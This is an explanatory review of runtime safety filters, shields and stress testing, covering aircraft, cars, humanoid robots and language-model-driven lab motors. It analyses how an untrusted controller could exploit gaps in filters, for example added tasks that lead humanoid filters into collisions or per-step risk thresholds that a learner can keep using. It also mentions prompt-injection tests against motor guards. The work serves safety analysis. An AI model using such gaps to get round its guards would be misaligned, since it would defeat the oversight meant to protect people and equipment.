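Corso and colleagues formalize the two aims. Let *x* be a sequence of events and *p*(*x*) its likelihood. Falsification searches for any *x* that violates the specification, while most-likely failure analysis, which includes adaptive stress testing, searches for the violating *x* with the largest *p*(*x*).

The second aim makes sense for ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues observe that a tester can nearly always produce a failure, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. A designer would learn very little from a list of such cases. Extra precautions in ACAS X also mean more alerts, because the system has to warn earlier. Its designers could make it act sooner against a sudden dive at a passing aircraft, but Lee and colleagues consider such dives so rare that the extra alerts have to weigh heavily in the decision.

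That reasoning depends on where *p* comes from. The traffic model describes pilots who are not trying to collide. Suppose an untrusted controller flies one of the aircraft, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that this controller produces the sequence *x*. The chance of failure is then

the sum of *q*(*x*) over every *x* that violates the specification,

and *p* does not appear in it. A sudden dive might have a likelihood of one in a trillion under the traffic model. If the controller is looking for a collision and knows that this dive causes one, it can choose the dive every time, and *q* is 1.

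Ranking failures by their likelihood *p* can prioritize the wrong repairs when a controller searches for collisions. If a system has two failures, with likelihoods of one in a million and one in a trillion, repairing the first removes nearly all the risk in ordinary traffic. But the same repair may achieve nothing against such a controller, because the controller can switch to the second failure.

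The same problem would apply to the gap in the pump's guard. A search for the most likely failure could still find the gap, but a designer who took its one-in-a-million likelihood as a forecast of how often it would occur might not fix the guard, even though a learning algorithm rewarded for pain relief could use the gap every day.

Deleting the log *p* term from the reward is not enough either. In Lee and colleagues' algorithm, each new seed makes the simulator draw events from the traffic model, so the search rarely tries actions that are unusual for ordinary pilots. To test an optimizing proposer, the search has to draw that proposer's actions from everything the aircraft and the filter's interface allow.

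Likelihood still matters for events that the untrusted controller cannot control, such as wind or the other pilot's behavior. A tester could let the search choose the controller's commands freely and penalize only unlikely outside events. The search would then favor failures that the controller could cause without relying on unlikely conditions. If the controller can cause a collision in ordinary weather with an ordinary pilot in the other aircraft, that failure should rank near the top, however strange the controller's flying looks.

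## Backup switches and shields: when a filter holds against every proposer

Some filters are proven to keep the system safe under any sequence of proposals. Whether such a proof exists depends mostly on what the filter checks before approving an action, and the most natural check is not enough.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show why using a system with three states, here called home, edge and crash. At home, the backup controller keeps the system there, and the untrusted controller moves it to the edge. At the edge, both controllers lead to the crash.

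Suppose the filter looks one step ahead and approves any action whose next state is not a crash. The untrusted controller proposes moving from home to the edge. The edge is not a crash, so the filter approves the move. At the next step the filter detects the danger and hands control to the backup, which crashes too.

Looking further ahead does not solve the problem. If the filter checks ten steps, we can add ten states between the edge and the crash, each leading only to the next. The crash is now 12 steps from home, so the filter still approves the fatal move.

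Real vehicles have this problem because of inertia. A car approaching a wall at 30 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, needs 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 meters to stop. A filter that looks two seconds ahead lets the car come within 60 meters before braking, so it hits the wall at about 17 meters per second. A three-second lookahead would be just enough at this speed, but at 40 meters per second the car needs 160 meters to stop and the same lookahead leaves it 120.

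An engineer who knows the car's top speed can choose a long enough lookahead, but the right length depends on how well the car can brake. Looking ahead several steps also requires predicting the proposer's later actions, which is difficult if the proposer is still learning.

### Staying where the backup works

A *recoverable set* is a set of states that meets two conditions:

- It contains no unsafe state.
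- From every state in the set, the backup controller's action leads to a state that is also in the set.

For the car, this is every combination of speed and distance in which the car can still stop before the wall. The filter accepts a proposal only if the next state is in the set, and otherwise uses the backup. Miller and colleagues prove by induction that this filter is safe:

1. The system starts in the set.
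2. Suppose it is in the set now. If the filter accepts the proposal, the next state is in the set, because the filter has just checked that. If the filter rejects the proposal, the backup acts, and the next state is in the set by the second condition.
3. The system therefore never leaves the set, and the set contains no unsafe state.

The argument does not depend on how the proposer picks its actions. A proposer that knows the filter's code and searches for a violation can do no more damage than one that acts at random.

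In some systems, every safe state is recoverable. The repaired pump guard can always block a dose, and the amount delivered in the last 60 minutes then stays the same or falls, so it's enough to check the next dose against the limit. An aircraft can't avoid danger by doing nothing, so its filter must keep it within a smaller set, the safe states from which it can recover.

This safety can make the filter stricter than necessary. In a second example from Miller and colleagues, the untrusted controller returns the system from the edge to home, but the backup still crashes from the edge, so the only recoverable set contains just home. The filter therefore never lets the untrusted controller act, although that controller could run forever without a crash.

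The refused move is harmless only if the untrusted controller returns home. If the controller failed at the edge, the backup would take over and crash. A backup that could also move from the edge to home would add the edge to the recoverable set and make the refusals unnecessary.

### Lookahead filters in simulation

Miller and colleagues compared three filters on simulated vehicles that follow a leader at close range. One filter simulates the untrusted controller for a short time and switches to the backup if the simulation becomes unsafe. Another computes a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach in that time, which allows for uncertainty but makes the filter more cautious. The third is a neural network that learned when to switch.

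The table shows the share of time each filter let the untrusted controller drive. The ranges cover three starting positions and speeds, except for the fleet.

| Scenario | Simulated lookahead | Reachable-region lookahead | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 66–70%, unsafe in 2 of 3 | 12–19%, unsafe in 1 of 3 | 54–72% |
| Vehicle in a plane | 65–69% | 20–36% | 48–53% |
| Same, with an obstacle | 51–52% | 76–78% | 49–54% |
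| Aircraft with obstacles | 66% | 65–66% | 86–89% |
| Fleet of four followers | no figure | 54% | 47% |

The only violations were in cruise control. Miller and colleagues call such violations unsurprising given the three-state example, but that explanation does not fit their set-up well. The example concerns filters that check only for unsafe states, as the lookahead filters did in the other scenarios. For cruise control, Miller and colleagues report working out and using a recoverable set, so the proof should have applied. The changed starting conditions may have put the car outside that set, where the proof does not apply.

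In a further test of 100 randomized trials per scenario, no violations occurred with either the reachable-region filter or the learned switch. In most of these scenarios, the reachable-region filter used a check with a known flaw, which the trials did not expose. The untrusted controllers were only trying to follow the leader, so they had no particular reason to enter states from which the backup could not recover.

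The learned switch looks best overall, but its guarantee is narrower. During training it earned a point for each step in which the untrusted controller drove, and a penalty for any violation. With a discount factor of γ, a maximum reward of *r* per step and a run of *n* steps, the penalty is

*r* ÷ (γⁿ × (1 − γ)).

For cruise control, with γ = 0.995 and *n* = 150, this is about 424. Even a violation at the very end of a run then cancels out the largest total reward the switch could earn. Miller and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under this reward is safe if any safe policy exists. But training may not find the best policy, and they treat the untrusted controller as a fixed part of the system, so anyone who replaced it would have to retrain the switch.

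### Checking a backup plan at run time

Recoverable sets are often too hard to compute. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid computing one by keeping a backup plan that works from the current state. They call a plan *permanently safe* if the system stays safe throughout the plan and then stays safe while repeating its last command forever. At each step:

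1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. A backup planner adds more commands to make a complete plan that starts with the proposed one.
3. The filter simulates the plan, or computes every state it could lead to if there is uncertainty. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

If the filter rejects the new plan, the system continues with the old one, which the filter has already checked. The safety proof is again by induction. The filter starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so it always has one. The backup planner can therefore be as unreliable as the untrusted controller.

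Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and try to fly straight across it, which would bring them together in the middle. Their backup planner uses neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The networks were built for two aircraft, and on their own they let three aircraft come within 175 feet of each other, below the usual minimum of 500.

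When the run-time check required at least 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the filtered system let them come as close as 1,600 feet and changed their routes much less. In a separate test with 12 robots, the filter rejected ten plans and kept every pair at least 1.724 units apart, above the limit of 1.7.

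Crossing the circle is a hard task, but nobody searched for commands that would defeat the filter. A related design has faced deliberate attacks. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a switch that can transfer voltage control in a small local power grid from a neural network to a backup controller. The researchers prove in advance that the backup can keep the voltage within its limits. They also derive a rule that switches to the backup if the proposed command could make the grid unsafe before the next check or leave it unrecoverable by then.

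In a detailed power-system simulator, the switch kept the grid safe even under adversarial attacks on the neural network. The theorem behind the switch covers every command the network could issue, so an attack on the network alone can succeed only if one of the theorem's premises is false. The test is therefore mainly evidence that the premises held in that simulator.

### How to compute a shield

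In the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead retrain the neural controller to be safer and let it regain control. A *shield* interferes less than either design. It blocks a reinforcement learner's unsafe actions and lets the learner choose among the rest.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compute a shield as a game between the controller and its environment:

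1. Divide the possible states into small cells.
2. For each cell and action, find the cells the system could reach next.
3. Discard every cell that contains an unsafe state.
4. Discard every cell in which each available action could lead to a discarded cell. Repeat until no more cells drop out.
5. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining cell.

The remaining cells are like a recoverable set, except that any action may provide the way out, not only that of one fixed backup. In Miller and colleagues' first example, the edge drops out because both actions there lead to a crash, so the shield allows only the backup's action at home. In the second example, the edge stays in, so the shield allows both actions at home and then requires the move home from the edge. This avoids the needless refusals.

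Many shields work with probabilities instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the chance of an eventual violation if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action's risk exceeds it, the shield allows the least risky one.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so small risks can add up. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a learner finds an action with exactly that chance of an immediate violation. If it takes the action 100 times, the chance of at least one violation is

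1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This is a temporal gap, and a learner will use it if the risky action earns more reward than the safe ones. In Pranger and Könighofer's test, a learner using shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% still had a small number of violations while crossing slippery ground next to lava. For a worst-case guarantee, a designer can treat the other agents as opponents and set the threshold to zero.

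Computing a shield for every state in advance can take hours. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues instead compute the shield during operation. They tested it on a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to be the first to eat all its own apples. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield works out the risk of each turn at the next crossing.

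The shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead, 15 in the first experiment. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the learner could therefore reach a position in which every action is dangerous. This is the same problem with fixed lookahead, although the shield at least evaluates each action as if the learner will choose the safest actions afterward.

### Removing the shield

Könighofer and colleagues also tested what learners do without their shield. They trained one learner with no shield and three with different shields. Two were *informed*, meaning the learner lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. One of these was strict and blocked any action with a risk above 1%, while the other allowed risks of up to 50%. Each learner then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

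| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four learners did about equally well, and none lost through a collision. Without it, the three that had trained behind a shield did much worse and had more collisions than the one that had trained without one.

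This is probably because a learner behind a shield never experiences a collision. If blocked actions carry no penalty, training doesn't steer it toward safe actions over dangerous ones. Penalizing blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too long before the collision it is meant to prevent, which makes the danger harder to learn.

This matters for anyone who plans to remove a shield after training. A learner with a perfect safety record behind a shield may be more dangerous once the shield is gone than a learner trained without one. The same could happen if the shield stayed in place but stopped working, for instance after a software update renamed the actions.

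Adding the shield only after training also worsens performance. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control test, a learner trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for one that received its shield after training. The second learner had built its strategy partly on actions that the shield then blocked.

None of these learners was looking for violations. The Snake learner in the table earned points for cutting off its opponent, which drew it into risky positions, but it lost 100 points for each game it lost, so it had a strong incentive to avoid collisions. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence of what a proposer rewarded for collisions could achieve against a shield with limited lookahead.

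### When the guarantee applies

Each of these proofs depends on premises. If any premise is false, the system can become unsafe even if the filter follows its rules perfectly.

**The model must be correct.** If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 meters per second each second, it needs 112.5 meters to stop from 30 meters per second. A filter still set for 90 meters will brake too late, and the car will hit the wall at about 13 meters per second. Designers can allow for model errors, as Mehmood and colleagues do by adding small random disturbances to their robots' motion, but the guarantee then holds only for disturbances up to the size they chose.

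To save time, Brorholt and colleagues simulate a few points in each cell instead of proving where every point could lead, which gives up part of the guarantee. For a controller that keeps a ball bouncing, their method took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for one that guarantees safety. One of their coarser shields, with two sample points per dimension, let the ball stop bouncing.

**The filter receives the true state.** Pranger and Könighofer's tool needs a function that converts the learner's observations into a state of the model. If that function is wrong, the shield's answer is correct for a state the learner isn't in. The car's filter would make the same kind of mistake if its sensor read 100 meters when the wall was 80 meters away.

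The safety guarantee assumes that the specification is complete. In Mehmood and colleagues' simulation, the F-16s' stored plan before they begin to cross is to fly in circles forever. This plan is permanently safe under a specification that covers only the distance between aircraft, but real aircraft would run out of fuel.

The proof assumes that the backup can act whenever the filter needs it. A stored plan protects against a planner that crashes or produces nonsense, but not against a jammed rudder. The proposer may also be able to use up something the backup needs. For example, if approved actions can drain a drone's battery, the definition of the recoverable set has to include battery level.

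**There is no delay.** If the car's brakes respond one second late, it travels another 30 meters, so it needs 120 meters in total to stop. The check itself can also cause delay. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee how long their shield will take, so they recommend it only where the learner can wait.

In Black-Box Simplex, a slow check is safe but undesirable, because the system continues with its old plan. Mehmood and colleagues' laptop simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Checking a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new action every two seconds. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would reduce the check to just over a second.

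Mehmood and colleagues' theorem requires a correct check, meaning that the filter accepts only plans that are permanently safe. For the robots, the filter tests whether they stay at least 1.7 units apart during the plan and whether their straight-line paths cross after it ends, but the second test has a gap.

Suppose a plan ends with two robots ten units apart, moving towards each other along parallel lines one unit apart. Their paths never cross, so the filter accepts the plan. If the filter rejects every later plan, the robots continue in straight lines and pass one unit from each other, closer than the 1.7-unit limit allows.

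This did not happen in the published runs, and the planner makes it unlikely by steering the robots outward, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any planner. The rule for the F-16s avoids the problem by requiring the distances between aircraft to be growing at the end of the plan. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speeds, a growing distance between them keeps growing.

### What a search can still test

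If the proof is valid, searching for bad proposals inside the same model can only reveal programming errors. The search should also vary the proof's assumptions. A tester could run the filter in a more detailed simulator and let the search choose the road surface, sensor error and braking delay as well as the proposals.

The recoverable set also provides a better score for this search than the distance to an accident. For the car, the score is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. A negative score means a premise has failed, even if the driver brakes in time, so the search can detect a broken guarantee before it finds a crash.

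*Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar set to choose where a search should start. The set contains states from which some controller could keep the car safe, whatever the car in front does within given limits. Starting at the set's boundary leaves the controller being tested little room for error, but a failure is still avoidable.

A standard falsification tool tested the cruise control in Comma AI, an open-source driving package, and found a violation in 68 of 100 searches, always because the car followed too closely. In 51 of these the car started inside the set, so a better controller could have avoided the violation. The other 17 may have been impossible to avoid, so counting all 68 against the controller could overstate its faults.

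Starting on the boundary of the set produces more failures in some tests, but not all. With no deliberate disturbance from the car in front, Comma AI violated the full specification from 44% of boundary starts and 15% of interior ones. But when the car in front braked hard, several simpler controllers failed about as often from interior starts as from boundary ones. In those tests the danger built up over time, so the starting point mattered less.

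Test results also depend on the choice of proposer. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent might have learned to behave safely and would then rarely challenge the shield. If a million random runs produce no violation, the failure rate for that agent is below about five in a million, with 99% confidence. But their method of building shields could miss a dangerous transition between two sample points, and a random agent may seldom reach it. A search could look for such transitions directly by starting near the edge of the allowed cells and trying points that the designers did not simulate.

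## A humanoid robot given one extra task

A humanoid robot has dozens of joints and can hit an obstacle with any part of its body, so a recoverable set is very hard to compute. Filters for these robots commonly correct one command at a time without working out where the correction leads. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven such filters and defeated all of them with requests an ordinary user could make.

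In a hospital example, a robot is delivering medication when a visitor asks it to also fetch a glass of water. Either task would be safe on its own, but fetching the water may leave the robot's body in a position from which the delivery ends in a collision.

### The smallest safe correction

Bao and colleagues used the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and a test suite for its filters described in *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The suite models the G1 as having 20 independent movements: seven in each arm, three at the waist and three for moving and turning the whole body. An ordinary controller computes the command that brings the hands to their targets, ignoring obstacles. The filter then changes that command as little as possible to satisfy a rule about a number called the *safety index*.

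In the simplest case, the index is the minimum permitted distance from an obstacle minus the actual distance. It is negative when the robot has room to spare and positive when the robot is too close. A *control barrier function* (CBF) filter limits how fast the index may change:

φ̇(x, u) ≤ −λ φ(x).

Here *x* is the robot's state (its joint positions and sometimes their speeds), *u* is the command, and φ(x) is the index in that state. The left side, φ̇(x, u), is the rate at which the index would change if the robot carried out *u*. The engineer chooses λ, a positive constant.

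Suppose the minimum distance is 5 cm and λ is 2 per second. When the hand is 25 cm from a shelf, the index is −20 cm and may rise by up to 40 cm per second, so the hand may approach at up to that speed. At 10 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at 5 cm the hand has to stop. If the controller commands 30 cm per second, the filter passes the command unchanged at 25 cm and cuts it to 10 cm per second at 10 cm. If the hand gets closer than 5 cm, the index becomes positive and the rule forces the hand back.

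*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) writes the condition with the opposite sign, so that positive means safe. It proves that a system that starts safe stays safe if, in every state, some permitted command satisfies the condition. The humanoid filters fail because engineers rarely establish that such a command always exists for a whole robot.

Two of the other filters act only once the index reaches zero. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) then makes the index fall at a fixed rate, η, while the Sublevel Safe Set algorithm (SSS) applies the CBF formula. The remaining four are versions of these three that loosen the rule when no command can satisfy it.

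### Too slow, or more than the motors can deliver

An arm has momentum, so its motors need time to stop it. When commands set accelerations, the index has to include speed:

index = minimum distance − distance + *k* × approach speed.

A fast hand then triggers the filter from further away. But the index can now fall just because the hand is slowing down, even as the hand gets closer to the obstacle.

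As an invented example, suppose the minimum distance is 5 cm, *k* is 0.2 seconds and a hand is approaching at 1 meter per second. The index reaches zero when the hand is 25 cm away. If SSA takes effect at that distance, the hand slows in time and stays at least 5 cm away. Now suppose SSA takes effect only at 12 cm and does no more than its rule requires, and the motors can slow the hand by at most 8 meters per second every second.

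| Required fall in the index (η) | Deceleration needed at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s | 5.5 m/s² | the hand hits the obstacle |
| 40 cm/s | 7 m/s² | the hand stops 2 cm away |
| 60 cm/s | 8 m/s² | the hand stops 3.8 cm away |
| 100 cm/s | 10 m/s² | no permitted command satisfies the rule |

With η at 10, the robot collides even though the filter satisfies its rule up to that point. With η at 100, the correction is *infeasible*, meaning that no command within the motors' limits meets the rule. Full braking would still stop the hand safely after about 6 cm, but the filter searches only for commands that meet its rule. Only values of η between about 25 and 60 work.

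Bao and colleagues derive both failures for general indexes of this kind. They show that a small enough response can end in a collision if the index already exceeds the minimum distance when the filter takes effect, as it does here (13 cm against 5 cm). The danger therefore comes from combining a low η with a filter that starts late against a fast approach.

They saw the same pattern in a simulated arm. With one particular added task, SSA failed at low values of η, succeeded at intermediate ones and failed again at high ones. At η = 20, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle kept changing, for instance from the wrist to the elbow. The motors cannot move every part away equally fast, and after some of these changes SSA found no solution.

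For a single obstacle, a correction exists only if

fastest fall the motors can cause ≥ required fall + rise from the robot's existing motion.

The controller's proposal does not appear in this condition. Once the robot is in a state that fails it, a better controller cannot help.

With several obstacles, the robot may be able to meet each requirement separately but not all of them at once. A hand that is too close to two facing shelves cannot move away from both. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) reports that such conflicts are common when a filter checks individual limbs in tight spaces. The paper's filter, p-SSA, loosens the rules only as much as needed to make a command possible. The robot then always has a command to carry out, but that command is not guaranteed to be safe.

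### How a permitted step leads to a dead end

The filters can steer a robot into such a state because they check only the current command. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in one of the simplest systems with momentum, which we can picture as a cart approaching a wall. The cart can change its speed by at most 1 meter per second every second. A filter treats the cart as safe if its approach speed is at most α times its distance from the wall.

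With α = 1 per second, a cart 10 meters from the wall may travel at 10 meters per second, but it needs 50 meters to stop. To keep satisfying the rule, it would have to slow by 10 meters per second every second, ten times what its brakes allow. The filter could have passed every earlier command, because the cart had not yet broken the rule and a permitted command still existed. A smaller α only makes the problem start further from the wall. The rule works at every distance only if α is zero, which forbids the cart from approaching the wall.

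Miller and colleagues' three-state example contains the same trap. A humanoid is harder to analyze than a cart because its ability to escape depends on the position of every joint, and it can put its hand at the same point in many postures.

### A formal test for two tasks

Bao and colleagues give an exact condition for the failure. Let *x*₀ be the robot's starting state, G₁ the original task and G′ the added one. Succ(x, G) is 1 if the robot completes task G from state *x*, and 0 otherwise. T(x, G) is the state in which it finishes. The added task exposes a gap if

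Succ(x₀, G₁) = 1,

Succ(x₀, G′) = 1,

Succ(T(x₀, G′), G₁) = 0.

In a compositional gap, the robot can do either the original task or the added task from where it stands, but it fails the original task after finishing the added one. Requiring the added task to succeed excludes requests that are impossible or dangerous in themselves, which a simple check of each new request could catch.

The first and last lines differ only in the robot's starting state. The added task causes harm through the posture and motion it leaves the robot in. The filter needs to predict what will happen next. A log of earlier tasks, the kind of memory that fixed the pump's guard, would add little because the filter already receives the robot's posture and motion as inputs.

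The test also makes the search manageable, because a target for one hand takes only three numbers, while a full description of the robot takes 20, or 40 with speeds. Only the control software can set the joints directly, so searching over targets also limits the tester to states that real requests can produce.

"Fails" includes getting stuck, so a robot that stops short of an obstacle and never finishes its delivery meets the third condition without touching anything. This may be a serious fault for a hospital, but it does not violate a specification that only forbids collisions. A tester who cares about collisions should count them separately from other failures.

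### What the search found

The search tool, SIREN, simulates an added task followed by the original one and scores the sequence. Collisions score highest, then runs that time out, then successes. A smaller distance from the obstacle also raises the score. SIREN uses the best results so far to choose what to simulate next, much as CMA-ES does in the falsification tools.

Before testing SIREN, Bao and colleagues checked that such failures exist. In simulated scenes with one obstacle, they looked for combinations of an added task and an obstacle position that met the formal test, and found at least one for each of the seven filters. Because they could put the obstacle wherever it would cause a failure, this proves that every filter can fail this way, but not that such failures are common. Some of the original tasks may also have succeeded only narrowly. The published table gives their closest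 distances as 0.02 to 0.27 cm, though these figures would be more plausible in meters.

For each filter, they then collected five scenes from SPARK in which they already knew that some added task caused a failure. Each search could try 125 added tasks per scene.

| Search | Scenes with a failure found | Failures found | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 of 40 | 1,760 | 35.2% |
| Random, starting near obstacles | 40 of 40 | 1,751 | 35.0% |
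| SIREN | 40 of 40 | 3,277 | 65.5% |
| SIREN, starting near obstacles | 38 of 40 | 3,006 | 60.1% |

The paper's abstract states that SIREN found three times as many failures as the baseline, but its introduction gives 1.86 times. The lower figure is correct, because the table lists 3,277 failures for SIREN and 1,760 for the baseline. The text also gives 35 scenes, five for each of seven filters, while the table has 40, and its percentages are correct only for 40 scenes of 125 trials each. The ratio of 1.86 holds either way, since both searches ran on the same scenes.

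SIREN's advantage matters less than one might expect from the ratio. Random search found a failure in every scene, and at a rate of 35% it would need about three tries on average. A tester who only wants to know whether one of these scenes has a gap hardly needs a guided search. SIREN's larger total may also include many nearly identical failures, because SIREN concentrates on areas where it has already succeeded. Guidance would probably help more in scenes where failures are rare, but Bao and colleagues selected scenes in which they had already found a failure.

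The random results are more worrying in another respect, because in these scenes about a third of the added tasks chosen without hostile intent made the original task fail. Real requests are not random points in space, but an ordinary user could clearly cause the same failure by accident.

Bao and colleagues also tried one added task per filter on a physical G1. They restricted the trial to upper-body movements around a single fixed obstacle, partly because a collision could ruin a $50,000 robot. Every filter had the same kind of failure on the robot as in simulation. With SSA, the arm completed the original task without contact but hit the obstacle when the added task came first. The failures are therefore not just simulator errors, but one scenario per filter is too few to show how often a simulated failure carries over to hardware.

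### What an attacker has to know

The attack assumes that the attacker knows which filter the robot uses and all its settings, where the obstacles are, and where the original task starts and ends. The attacker also needs a simulator or an identical robot on which to run the search, and the target robot must accept a new task before finishing the original one. Bao and colleagues argue that someone could buy the same model, extract its software, and observe a public space. They do not explain how the attacker would get the new task inserted at the right moment.

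These assumptions would be hard for an outsider to meet, but the manufacturer's own testers ordinarily have the access required, so the assumptions do little to weaken the method as an audit.

Many of the filters also require knowledge of the surroundings. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares recent filters and notes that p-SSA gets obstacle positions from an external headset, while ConstrainedMimic, another recent system, assumes known geometry. A robot that locates obstacles with its own camera will make errors, which could spoil a planned attack or cause new failures. Bao and colleagues did not test a complete robot with its own perception.

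The failures may also depend on the controller. SPARK's standard controller ignores obstacles, so the filter has to do all the collision avoidance. A robot that first planned a path around the obstacle might rarely enter states where the filter fails.

Bao and colleagues state that no manufacturer yet includes these filters in a humanoid's default configuration. The results are a warning about a design, and nobody has reported such an attack on a deployed robot.

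### Why better settings are not enough

Both failures depend on the filter's settings, but tuning may not eliminate them. Separate evidence from SPARK suggests that good settings for one scene may be poor for another. Sun and colleagues reported that the CBF filter, with its best settings, scored 0.98 out of 1 for avoiding ten fixed obstacles but only 0.37 for ten moving ones.

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, varied the number of fixed obstacles instead. With five obstacles, four of the five filters had no collisions. With 15, the CBF filter had the fewest time steps in collision, at 35. With 30, a filter of another type did slightly better, with 96 time steps in collision to the CBF filter's 106. The study covered one task and only a few runs, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Some runs also produced repeated "No Solution"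 messages, which indicate an infeasible correction, but Ghosh and colleagues did not count them.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair Bao and colleagues propose is to stop users from adding tasks ahead of ones already on the schedule. This makes the robot less flexible, and it removes the attacker's control over timing but leaves the gap in place. The robot can still fail in the same way if the fetching task happens to come before the delivery in the normal schedule.

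The paper also considers a monitor that halts the robot when it hits something. An ordinary emergency stop can make a humanoid fall over, so the monitor would need to stop the robot while keeping it balanced. Even then, it would act only after the first contact.

A more thorough repair is to compute the index from the robot's predicted motion. Ames and colleagues describe a version that simulates an evasive maneuver, such as hard braking, and sets the index to the smallest safety margin during it. This keeps the robot in a recoverable set, with the maneuver as its backup, but the index is hard to compute for a complicated robot. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying in advance that a correction exists throughout a region, but it applies only to systems with linear dynamics,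 which excludes a moving humanoid.

Several recent filters also account for disturbances such as pushes. This matters for humanoids because a safety guarantee derived for the planned motion may weaken when the real robot deviates from that plan, as *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out.

In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a game against the worst disturbance within a fixed limit. They prove that their exact filter always has a valid correction if the robot starts in a safe state. Computing the exact filter for a complicated robot is impractical, so they train neural networks to approximate it, and the proof does not cover this neural version. In 50 simulated trials under adversarial pushes, a four-legged robot stayed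 safe every time with the neural version, 38% of the time with a filter that switches to a backup at the last moment, and 16% of the time with no filter. The pushes came from the same learned adversary that the neural version uses in its check, so an adversary trained separately would be a harder test.

*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) measures safety by the least total disturbance that would make a fallback controller fail, so a robot moving away from a nearby wall counts as safer than one heading towards it from the same distance. This suits brief, strong pushes, which can make a filter built for a constant worst case too cautious. In tests with a real four-legged robot and a drone that turned towards it unexpectedly, the method had the best safety rate of the filters compared. It depends on a good fallback controller, and its guarantee again applies to the exact measure, not the learned estimate.

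*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) also protects against manipulated camera images by finding every state consistent with what the camera shows. In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft, each check took 0.032 seconds. The preparation takes more computation, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. The aircraft has three, so ten grid points for each give 1,000 combinations, while the 20 joint and body positions of SPARK's humanoid would give 10²⁰. The safety proof also covers only systems with a single control input.

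None of these groups tested its filter against added tasks. An exact version should still prevent the collisions, because its guarantee does not depend on which tasks the robot receives. The robot might still get stuck, since a filter can keep it safe by preventing it from finishing its tasks.

Until such filters work on whole humanoids, a robot could apply the formal test before accepting a request. It would simulate the new task and then the rest of its schedule from the resulting state, and decline or postpone the request if anything failed. SIREN's searches took about half a minute per candidate on a desktop processor, which is slow for a busy robot but tolerable for a delivery. The check would miss failures that depend on a person moving or an obstacle's position differing from the model, so the robot would have to repeat it whenever the scene changed.

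## Fixed checks on machines run by language models

A humanoid's filter has to correct continuous motion, whereas a language model running laboratory equipment usually sends separate commands, such as "move this motor to 40 mm". A guard can accept or refuse each command with a few comparisons, which makes it much easier to write and test, but someone still has to decide what it should compare.

APEXA's programmers fixed the limits in advance. RoboGuard, a guard for mobile robots, has a language model write new rules for each scene and uses fixed code to enforce them.

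### Five checks on a motor

APEXA runs at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron (a large X-ray research facility) in Illinois. Most of its 61 tools analyze detector data, but 13 deal with motors. Before a motor command goes out, code on the server checks five things:

- whether the target position is within the range set in software
- whether a limit switch, a sensor at the end of the motor's travel, rules out the move
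- whether the move covers more than half of the motor's range
- whether the speed is within bounds
- whether a jog, which is continuous motion with no target position, would last too long

The developers tested these checks with 50 scenarios covering eight kinds of unsafe request. Five kinds match the five checks. The other three are contradictory commands, rapid moves on several axes without an interlock, and prompt injection, in which hostile text includes instructions to ignore the limits.

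Each scenario ran once with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 200 trials in total, and no unsafe command got through. The motor controller was simulated, so a failure could not damage anything.

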